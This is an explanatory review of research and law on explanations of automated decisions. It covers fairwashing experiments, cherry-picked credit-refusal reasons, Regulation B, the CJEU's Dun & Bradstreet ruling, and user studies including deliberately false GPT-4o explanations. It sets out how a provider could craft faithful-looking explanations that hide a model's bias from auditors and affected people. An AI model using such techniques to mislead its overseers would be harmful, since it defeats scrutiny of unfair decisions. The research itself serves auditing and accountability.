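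On the census data, the gap between women and men fell from 13 percentage points in the model to 5.8 in the explanation, which had a fidelity of 90.8%. On the court data, the racial gap fell from 17 points to 8, but fidelity was only 74.8%. A careful auditor should reject an explanation that disagrees with the model on a quarter of its decisions, so the census result is more worrying.

Explaining one decision at a time was easier. Aïvodji and colleagues examined 2,634 women who got the unfavourable prediction from the census model, in cases where it treated men and women with similar records unequally. For each woman, the program found a list of rules that gave her the same outcome as the model but treated men and women with records like hers equally. Each woman would have received an explanation that was accurate for her own case and showed no sign of unfairness.

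In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues extended the test to four datasets and several kinds of model. Explanations with at most half the model's unfairness still matched its decisions more than 92% of the time on the census data, 96% on a bank's marketing data, 81% on the court data and 90% on credit-card defaults. The credit-card result is weaker evidence, because the models' unfairness there was never more than about 4 points.

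The follow-up also tried two ways of catching the deception. An investigator might check whether the explanation's fidelity dropped on people the company had not used to build it, or after the company updated its model. It barely dropped in most cases. One explanation that matched a neural network 95% of the time matched three other kinds of model 93% to 95% of the time.

But a high-fidelity explanation can hide only so much unfairness. The most trusted bail explanation disagreed with its model in 1.8% of cases. If two groups are equally large, this can change the gap between them by at most 3.6 percentage points. If the bail model produced a large racial gap, its explanation would have reproduced most of it, and anyone who compared the explanation's predictions for Black and white defendants could have seen it, even though the rules didn't mention race. Aïvodji and colleagues' method of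 fairwashing shrinks the gap in the explanation's predictions, which requires giving up some fidelity.

Companies could also build models that mislead standard explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, according to a research summary in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). An explanation that matches the model much better for one group than for another may be a sign of fairwashing, according to the same summary. But some difference is inevitable whenever a stand-in is imperfect, and no known method rules out fairwashing. The experiments took place in laboratories and did not examine any company's explanations, so they are evidence only about what a company could do.

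### Larger studies of biased models

In a later, larger experiment on a related question, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues asked 350 people to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time (*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 2023). The participants got advice from an AI that the researchers had trained to be biased against women. For some participants, the AI used gender directly. For others, it used the applicant's university and counted attendance at a women's college against her. About three-fifths of the participants also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

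These charts were faithful, unlike the misleading bail explanations. People who saw them were better at recognising that the AI was unfair when it used gender, but the charts made no significant difference when it used university. Even a faithful explanation can therefore hide a bias if the model relies on a substitute and readers do not recognise it as one.

The law students who saw race and gender in the bail model's explanation said they would not deploy the model, but the loan study suggests that they might still have followed its advice. In both versions of the loan task, people who saw the charts predicted repayment for fewer women than people who saw only the AI's advice. Those whose charts included gender were more aware of the bias and still followed it more. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may have helped people rationalise the unfair predictions.

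*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) describes another experiment, which raised trust by adding information. It used a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been 94.8% accurate. The 83 participants judged eight candidates each. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and details of similar candidates.

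Everything on the screen was true, but none of the added information helped anyone judge whether the model was fair. People who saw all of the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. Nobody fully worked out the rule. People who saw more information also rated the model as fairer across races, but their ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly.

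### Letting readers question the model

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tried a remedy. They let the six law students who had not taken part in the main test use MUSE to explore different explanations. A student could ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races, and MUSE would produce rules arranged by race. One of the six then said he or she would trust the model.

That is close to the 9.1% among students who saw the model's own rules, but one yes out of six people is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 64%. The researchers also supplied a tool that answered questions about race accurately. A deployer whose interests conflict with the reader's has little reason to provide one.

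They also suggested causal explanations, which would show what happens when one feature changes and the rest stay the same. In the two-number example, entering (0.4, −0.4) would reveal which feature the model used. This method requires access to the model, which an outside auditor might have. It would also miss the bias in Goyal and colleagues' university model, because that model never received the applicant's gender.

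A more direct remedy is to tell people that the model is biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 Americans make parole decisions on their own, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates averaged 26.6 percentage points on their own, 16.7 with the recommendation, and 11.1 with both the recommendation and the chart.

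The improvement is probably smaller than these figures. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart, and luck produces larger differences over fewer decisions. Someone with no racial bias who was right 60% of the time, which was about the average, would show a difference of around 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. By this arithmetic, the unequal numbers of decisions could account for most of the improvement, although Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the unequal numbers did not matter. The charts also showed randomly generated figures instead of the bias of a real model.

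The loan study offers better evidence. Halfway through, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the AI had predicted repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some participants whose AI considered university also learned how strongly each university was associated with women or men. For participants who also had the charts, these disclosures made the university bias easier to recognise and led to more equal decisions. Participants without the charts became more aware of the unfairness when they learned about both the bias and the universities, but their decisions did not become significantly more equal.

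## Credit refusals: who chooses the stated reasons

The misleading bail explanations failed to match their model's output for a few defendants in every hundred, and an auditor could look for those mismatches. A lender can direct an applicant's attention without creating any mismatch, because a refusal usually has several correct explanations and the lender chooses which one to send.

### Two correct letters for one refusal

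Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least $40,000 and debt of at most $10,000, and also anyone with savings of at least $20,000. An applicant with an income of $35,000, debt of $8,000 and savings of $5,000 meets neither condition, so the lender refuses her.

The lender could tell her to raise her income by 5, or it could tell her to raise her savings by 15. Either change would be enough on its own. A lender that sells savings accounts may prefer to mention savings. The applicant might then spend years paying into one of those accounts when a modest pay rise would have got her the loan, although the lender never told her anything false.

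A rule that lenders must state the smallest change would not determine which change they state, because the smallest one depends on how changes are measured. In dollars, the income change is smaller. But software that searches for counterfactuals often rescales each feature first, since a dollar of income, a dollar of savings and a year of age are not comparable. Suppose incomes in the lender's files span a range of 100 and savings a range of 500. The income change is then 5% of its range and the savings change is 3%, so the savings change is smaller. If the measure is how many features change, the two are equal.

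Feature attribution leaves a similar choice open. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing up a joint result. One version replaces the refused applicant's features, one at a time, with those of an approved applicant, whom someone has to choose. It does this in every possible order and credits each feature with the average change it causes.

| Approved applicant used for comparison | Income's share | Debt's share | Savings' share |
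|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50, debt 5, savings 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Income 30, debt 5, savings 25 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Income 50, debt 5, savings 25 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Every row is a correct calculation for the same applicant and the same lending rule.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in a more realistic simulation of credit records. One refused applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the late payments contributed most to the low score. The heavy use of credit contributed most when they instead used passing applicants with more similar payment histories, who were using 27% of their credit on average.

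### How much explanation methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against the denial in another.

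To measure disagreement, the researchers took the top k features from each of two explanations, for some chosen number k, and calculated:

feature agreement = number of features on both lists ÷ k

Rank agreement is stricter because it counts a shared feature only if it has the same position on both lists. Suppose one method ranks income first, savings second and debt third, while another ranks savings first, income second and debt third. Feature agreement is 100%, but rank agreement is 33%, because only debt has the same position on both lists. If a refusal letter gave only one reason, that reason would be income under the first method and savings under the second.

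Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on the COMPAS court data, which has 7 features, and on German Credit, which has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the court data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, possibly because more features can be ordered in more ways. They also disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a simpler statistical model.

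Later studies of credit data have confirmed the disagreement. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) compared the ten most important features according to several methods, again on German Credit. Different versions of SHAP gave the same ten, but only six of these were in LIME's top ten. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of models that predict credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. Their rank correlation implies that they put 20 of the 28 pairs of shared features in the same order, when chance would give 14 on average. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owned a home, was only eleventh according to SHAP.

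Even if a lender always uses SHAP, the ranking of reasons depends on which model it trains. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models of credit-card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest features kept fairly stable ranks across models, but the ranks of those in the middle varied a lot. The main reason in a refusal letter may therefore be fairly stable, but the reasons further down could have been different if the lender had trained another model on the same data.

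Counterfactual explanations offer even more choice. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used a common type of model and found more than 100 such explanations for each applicant in the German Credit dataset. Goethals and colleagues show what ten search programs produced for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One program found nothing. One changed only the applicant's bank account, and another changed only the applicant's other investments. A fourth changed all 14 features, including sex.

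Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, tested this on a much larger scale. They ran ten counterfactual methods, SHAP and a rule-based method called Anchors on 40 datasets and two kinds of model, producing over 192,000 explanations. When several counterfactuals were available, a dishonest provider could choose among them to keep a particular feature out of the explanation or to include one.

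The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. LIME estimates how a model behaves for applicants similar to the one refused, while SHAP compares the applicant with other people. Bordt and colleagues accept this, but point out that nothing establishes which one a lender should measure. In practice, developers often choose by habit. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

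### What a lender could do with the choice

Goethals and colleagues describe how a provider could get the explanation it wants without changing the model. It could switch to a different kind of explanation, although applicants who compared letters might notice if one had received a chart and another a sentence. It could keep the method but change its settings, such as how it measures distance or which features it may alter. If the method involves chance, as LIME does, the provider could rerun it until a convenient explanation appeared.

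Fairwashing is the best-known motive for doing this, but a company could also use explanations to shift blame. After a crash, for example, the maker of a self-driving car could choose an explanation that points to human error instead of a design flaw.

Providers could promote their beliefs by presenting a model's results selectively. Goethals and colleagues imagine a group that wants stricter language requirements for immigrants and has a model that predicts who will integrate successfully. The group could highlight language skills and employment as the main factors and play down government support. People might mistake this selective account of the model for a fact about immigration.

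A lender could also use explanations to discourage applicants it does not want. It could tell preferred applicants to raise their income by 5, and tell others with the same finances to raise their savings by 15. The lending rule would treat both groups identically, so an investigator who tested the model for discrimination would find none. The discrimination would be entirely in the advice, and the investigator would have to compare letters to see it.

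Lenders also set interest rates, so besides promoting its savings accounts, a lender could suggest a change that would qualify the applicant for the rate most profitable to the lender. Similarly, a hospital might favour explanations that point towards expensive treatments, and a health insurer might favour those that point towards cheap ones.

Goethals and colleagues present these as scenarios and do not document any company acting on them. They say a provider might choose for good reasons, such as to avoid an explanation that reinforces a stereotype, but they doubt that companies should have the authority to make that choice.

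### Why an auditor might miss it

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, by Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, defines an explanation as cherry-picked if a better one was available by the provider's own standard. The paper examines whether an auditor could catch a provider cherry-picking. The definition's weakness is that the provider can choose its standard after seeing the options.

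In one example, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. The bank's software finds that she would have got the loan if she had been a man with €3,000 more income. It also finds that she would have got it if she had been a year older, with €1,000 more income and a permanent job. If the standard is to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, the bank should report the first, which changes two features instead of three. But the bank can say that it uses a common measure of distance on rescaled features. By that measure, the second counterfactual is slightly closer to her actual situation (1.025 compared with 1.044), so the bank can leave gender out and still claim to have followed its standard.

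The researchers then tried this on US census records. Their imaginary provider secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, marital status or family relationship, but told the auditor that it preferred explanations with fewer changes. The auditor had the provider's code and could rerun everything. In the first ten cases, the provider's explanations were as short as the best available, so the auditor had no evidence of cheating. In eight of the first 100 cases, a shorter explanation existed.

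Auditors with less access have a harder task, because honest explanations also vary by chance. The team repeatedly ran a randomized search program, both with all features and without the sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted search needed fewer changes on average. An auditor therefore cannot assume that cherry-picked explanations will look worse than honest ones.

A perfect rerun shows that the provider's stated procedure could have produced the explanation, but not how many other explanations the provider looked at and threw away.

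### When lender and applicant want different things

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot serve their legal purpose in adversarial contexts, where the provider and the recipient have opposed interests. A bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has an incentive to choose one that is hard to contest. Engineers debugging their own model are in a cooperative context, where a wide choice of explanations helps because they want the most informative one.

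Lawmakers want explanations to help people trust decisions, contest them and do better next time. Bordt and colleagues argue that an explanation can do this only if it is true, and that for a complicated model there is generally no single true reason to check it against. A bank can influence the explanation through its choice of method, settings, comparison data and even which of several equally accurate models it uses. In one test with a typical applicant from the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals (changes to the application that would reverse the decision) that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision.

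They also found that an explanation can look much the same whether or not the model behind it is any good. They trained one model that recognised breast cancer with 96% accuracy, and another of the same type on randomly assigned diagnoses. The SHAP explanations for the two were hard to tell apart.

Bordt and colleagues argue that having an outside examiner check the explanations does not make them useful. To confirm that an explanation matches the model, the examiner must be able to submit test cases to the model. But with that access, she could test directly whether the model treats men and women differently, and ignore the bank's explanation.

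The argument is stronger for applicants who want to contest a decision than for those who want to improve their chances. An applicant who raises her savings to 20 will get the loan as long as the lender keeps its rule, so the advice works even if the lender chose it selfishly. But a true statement about savings cannot help her find out whether the lender discriminates against women. The claim that no true reason exists also goes further than necessary, at least for simple rules. In the savings example, the full reason for the refusal is that the applicant met neither condition. The rule does not determine which half of that reason the lender should mention, which is enough to create the conflict of interest.

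Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) had already raised this concern about American refusal letters in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. They argue that these letters and counterfactuals both pick out a few features, which gives decision makers unchecked power. They also warn of a gap between the features in a model and what people can actually do. For example, an applicant might have to change jobs to earn 5 more, and a lender that also scores job history could then mark her down for the change.

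Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, built an explanation system to defend a deliberately discriminatory model. The system could give most people who saw only their own case a justification that withstood checking. When the researchers compared justifications across cases, many contradicted each other. But honestly simplifying a model can also produce contradictions, and the researchers found no clear threshold for distinguishing honest simplification from deception.

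### Fixed methods, several explanations or simpler models

One response is to set the explanation method before anyone applies for a loan. Hinns and colleagues want providers to declare their settings, random numbers and computing budget in advance, and want regulators to agree on standards for sectors such as banking. Goethals and colleagues would give the people affected a say in those standards and, in the meantime, require companies to disclose which method and settings they use.

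A fixed method would stop a lender from steering one applicant towards savings and another towards income. But if lenders could choose the method, the one in the savings example could choose the rescaled distance, which makes savings the smaller change, and apply it to everyone. The remedy therefore works only if someone other than the lender sets the method.

Another reply is to require several explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining automated decisions with counterfactuals, and suggested that several diverse ones may often help more than the single closest one. This would work well in the savings example, where two sentences cover both routes to approval. It works less well when there are more than 100 routes, because the lender again has to choose which to show. Readers also may not use every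 explanation they are given, as the credit-card interviews by Xuan and colleagues showed.

Lenders could also use models simple enough to read. The savings rule fits in a sentence, so the lender could publish it and let applicants decide which condition to aim for. A simpler model can be almost as accurate. On German Credit, Bordt and colleagues' complex model was right 76% of the time and logistic regression 74%. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, much as a traditional credit scorecard does. But this is one small dataset, and two percentage points could be worth a lot of money to a large bank.

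Simple models are the most promising solution, because an applicant who can read the whole rule does not depend on the lender to choose which reasons to give. But Bordt and colleagues knew of no research on whether such models still work when the provider has something to hide. Lenders also resist publishing their rules, and the law partly protects that secrecy.

### What American lenders must tell applicants

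In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. This message is called an adverse action notice. According to the law firm Venable (2023), the duty also covers existing customers, for example when a lender closes an account.

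As Sudjianto and Burakov explain, the reasons must relate to factors that the lender considered or scored. A lender cannot blame an applicant's job history if its model ignores job history. But if the model uses both income and savings, this requirement does not settle which one the lender should state. The official interpretations of Regulation B describe more than one acceptable way to select reasons, including comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score and comparing her with all applicants. In the simulation, the leading reason changed with the comparison group even though both groups consisted of people who had passed, and a lender could apparently defend either reason.

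The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees these rules, applied them to AI in two circulars. Its 2022 circular advised that the duty to give reasons is the same for every credit decision, so a lender is not excused because it uses a "black-box" model that it does not understand well enough to give those reasons.

Regulation B comes with a sample form that has a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that lenders using AI may not rely on the checklist if its reasons do not accurately and specifically identify why they refused the applicant. If the refusal was based on an unusual piece of data, the lender could not tick the closest reason on the list instead.

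The 2022 circular was one of 67 guidance documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's online library entry for CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Many of them interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B, the law firm Steptoe notes in *CFPB withdraws guidance on immigrant fair lending* (2026). In January 2026 the bureau also withdrew a joint statement with the Department of Justice on immigrants' access to credit. It said it now publishes guidance only when doing so is necessary and makes the rules easier to follow, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB and DOJ Withdraw 2023 Statement on ECOA and Noncitizen Borrowers*.

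Withdrawing a circular does not change the Act or the regulation, because circulars are policy statements that advise enforcement agencies. A lender in late 2026 must still give specific reasons based on factors it actually used, however complicated its model. The 2023 circular's answer about the checklist is based on this requirement, so its substance does not depend on the circular's status. The withdrawal removed an official statement that complexity is no excuse, and perhaps some of the pressure to comply.

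### A refusal over ten euros a month

The main European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy enough. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it.

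Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more. In 2019 a federal court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough, but the company provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK then took the city to court.

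The Vienna court found clear signs that the information CK had received was wrong. The score Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to her suggested very good credit, but the actual assessment had led to her being refused a contract costing €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court thought she should get the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

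The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the GDPR requires. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues had written that whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation was an open question that this court would have to settle. The court settled it on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, holding that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them came about.

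The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how, and can contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. A company can't avoid this duty by saying that its system is complicated. Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the score it had disclosed to CK and the one behind the refusal.

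The judges added that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but it leaves open which of the possible differences a company must mention. The judgment does not settle whether a sentence about savings would be enough in the savings example. The lender could argue that it would, and the applicant could reasonably reply that someone who has heard only about savings does not know the principles the lender actually applied.

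### Trade secrets

Companies often cite trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information about a model. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever disclosure would endanger a company's business or trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion, because a national law cannot decide in advance how the interests of the company and the individual will balance in every case.

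A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must instead give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the individual may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union stressed that the outcome should not be a refusal to provide any information at all.

This procedure may matter more than the explanation, because Hinns and colleagues found that cherry-picking can hardly ever be detected from explanations alone. An authority that obtains the scoring method could compare it with the letter, or run the direct tests that Bordt and colleagues recommend. But it would first need a complaint, a company that claimed secrecy, and staff who could examine a model. The process can also be slow. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the federal court's ruling and the judgment in Luxembourg.

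### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on output from a high-risk AI system, a category that includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer to explain the role of the AI system and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article applies only where EU law does not already provide this right.

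Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. For uses such as credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but depends on the same high-risk category, so applicants probably can't rely on it before then. Even when they can, the lender will be the first to decide which elements of a refusal are the "main" ones.

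## Price and lending experiments: how explanations shift what people attend to

A lender that publishes a simple scoring rule can no longer choose which reasons to reveal, but even a complete and accurate account of a model can distract its reader. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. In two of the experiments and part of a third, people who could see exactly how the model worked were worse at correcting its largest mistakes.

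### One set of predictions, four presentations

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as the number of bedrooms, the floor area and the distance from the subway. Four groups also saw a model's prediction, which was the same across those groups for every apartment but one.

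The presentation differed between groups. The model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and the researchers either showed its workings or hid them, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. The two-fact model started from a fixed amount, then added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. These workings were the model itself, not a post-hoc explanation, so they were perfectly faithful.

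After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The first ten were ordinary, and the last two were included to exploit the large sum the model added for each bathroom. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers had made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms in the made-up apartment added $700,000 to its predicted price, because the model did not account for how unusual the combination was.

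People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who used the eight-fact model with its workings hidden. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely, although most people would have done better by copying the model than by adjusting its predictions.

People who saw the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who did not (p = 0.003). The two-bathroom apartment was real, so the researchers could compare the estimates with its actual price. People who saw the workings made larger errors on this apartment too, and people with no model did better than those who had one.

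The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and with all prices divided by ten, to bring them closer to typical American prices. The results were much the same, so unfamiliarity with New York prices does not explain them.

### Overload or anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the cause was information overload, with the extra numbers on the screen keeping people from noticing that the apartment had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Another possible cause is anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen or written down pulls their next estimate towards it. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their final estimate. People who knew how the model worked could guess its inflated prediction quite accurately, so their anchor was too high. The others apparently assumed that the model would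 allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower prediction.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard about the model. This time, people who saw the model's workings corrected its mistakes about as well as everyone else. This fits the overload account, because pricing an apartment first makes people look at it properly. But pricing first also changed their anchor, because the screen now showed their own first price instead of their guess about the model.

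The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and used only the two-fact model. Without that anchor, people who saw the workings still corrected the model less, so anchoring cannot be the whole cause. About half of the participants also saw a red message on two made-up apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms, asking them to take the "unusual combination" into consideration. People who got the message corrected the model more, and among them seeing the workings no longer made a significant difference. The gap disappeared for the apartment of 726 square feet, and the smaller gap that remained for the one of 350 square feet could be due to chance (p = 0.101).

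This is good evidence that many people had missed the odd layout, but not conclusive. The message told participants what to do as well as what to look at, so it could also have changed the estimates of people who had noticed the third bathroom but thought it unimportant. "Overload" may also be too strong a word for the effect of a starting amount and two weights. The eight-fact model with visible workings, which showed far more numbers, did lead to the worst estimates on ordinary apartments, but the researchers had not predicted this and found it when they went back over their data.

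The researchers designed the misleading apartments by reading the model's weights to see how much it added for a bathroom. Seeing inside a model helps someone who has time to look for its faults, but someone judging one apartment after another may be better off without the extra numbers, at least at first. The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and hiding the model's workings until users ask to see them.

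### Lending to competitive strangers

In the apartment experiments, people who could see the model's workings stuck too closely to a wrong prediction. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that post-hoc explanations also made people rely more on an AI's recommendations, even when these were wrong. But Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) found in *Expl(AI)ned* that explanations can lead people to reject good advice. They studied whether explanations change how much weight people give to each fact, and whether the change lasts once people no longer have the AI.

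In the first study, 607 laypeople played a lending game. For each decision, a player had 10 units of money and saw ten traits of a stranger, including how competitive, patient and agreeable the stranger was. The player could keep the money or lend it, ending with 20 units if the stranger repaid and nothing otherwise. Lending therefore earned more on average than keeping the money if the chance of repayment was above 50%. The strangers were real people who had chosen whether to repay in an earlier study.

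Players first made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI that predicted whether each stranger would repay. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw coloured bars showing LIME scores for how much each trait had contributed to it. Finally, everyone decided about the original ten strangers again, without the AI. Nobody told them that these were the same people or how their loans had turned out.

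Bauer and colleagues calculated a trait's weight from how strongly it affected the probability that a player would lend. The table gives the changes they attribute to the LIME scores, beyond the effect of seeing predictions.

| Trait | Change in weight with LIME scores on screen | Change in weight afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | +95% | +59% |
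| Agreeableness | −45% | No significant change |

Players who had seen only predictions showed no significant lasting change in how much weight they gave any trait. People therefore learned something from the explanations that they did not learn from predictions alone.

What players learned from the explanations made their decisions worse. Both groups began at about 60% correct. With the AI, players who saw only its predictions were right 63.1% of the time, while those who also saw explanations were right 57.5% of the time. When the players later decided without the AI, the figures were 62.7% and 56.5%. The AI alone was right in about 69% of cases.

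Most of the harm came from players' decisions about very competitive strangers. When the AI predicted that one of these strangers would repay, players who saw explanations refused to lend 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players who didn't. The most competitive strangers repaid about as often as the rest (77.4% and 79.8%). The AI's prediction already accounted for competitiveness, so a player who overruled it because of a long bar for that trait in effect counted it twice. Bauer and colleagues warn that explanations may draw people's attention away from the prediction itself, which these players gave 27% less weight.

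### Estate agents and confirmation bias

Players had distrusted competitive strangers from the start, and the LIME scores seemed to confirm this. Players had also given agreeableness by far the most weight, which looked like a mistake given the scores. They relied on agreeableness less while the scores were on screen, but went back to it afterwards. This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs and discount information that doesn't.

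A second study tested this directly with 153 people from the German property industry, with almost 14 years of experience on average. They estimated asking prices per square metre for apartments that differed in three ways: whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted Green. Before and after this task, participants used sliders to show how many euros they thought each fact added to or took off the price. During the task, one group had no help, a second saw an AI's price predictions, and a third saw the predictions with a SHAP value in euros for each fact.

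Participants who saw SHAP values changed their stated beliefs by €299 on average. Those who did not see SHAP values changed theirs by about €165, whether or not they had seen predictions. That is roughly how much people's answers change when they have learned nothing from an explanation.

Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming a participant's belief if both moved the price in the same direction, for example if both treated a balcony as raising it. When the explanation contradicted the belief, an extra €100 in the SHAP value was associated with an increase of about €30 in the participant's later belief, compared with €47 when it confirmed the belief. For beliefs that participants had been confident about, the increases were €15 after a contradicting explanation and €45 after a confirming one. For less confident beliefs, confirmation made no significant difference. The contrast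 between confident and less confident beliefs could be due to chance, but the overall bias toward confirming explanations is clear.

Participants also applied these beliefs to a market the AI had no data on. At the end, each participant priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market, without any help. Those who had not seen an AI in the experiment gave an average price of €4,752 in a district with few Green voters and €5,231 in one with many. Those who had seen SHAP values gave averages of €3,140 and €6,092. The gap between these last two averages is more than twice the gap the SHAP values had shown for Frankfurt and Cologne.

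The exact size of this effect is uncertain, because each average comes from at most about two dozen people, and the result for districts with many Green voters was significant only at the 10% level. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Still, experienced professionals applied a pattern from one market to another, though nobody had told them it held there.

### Correct answers with incorrect reasons

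Both studies used genuine LIME and SHAP explanations. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberately incorrect ones. In August 2024, 160 Americans sorted photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian, with answers and explanations written by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The answers were always right, but some participants got explanations that described features of a different style. The researchers made sure that these features appeared in the photograph. These explanations therefore directed people to real details that were not the reason for the answer, and an auditor who checked only the answers would have found nothing wrong.

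Each group had 40 people. They sorted twelve photographs with or without the AI, then six more alone. Finally, they described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions.

| What participants received | Correct in the main task | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answers only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
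| Answers with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers with incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While the AI was available, people shown incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people shown correct ones, because they more often overruled its correct answers. People shown incorrect explanations did about as well as people shown none.

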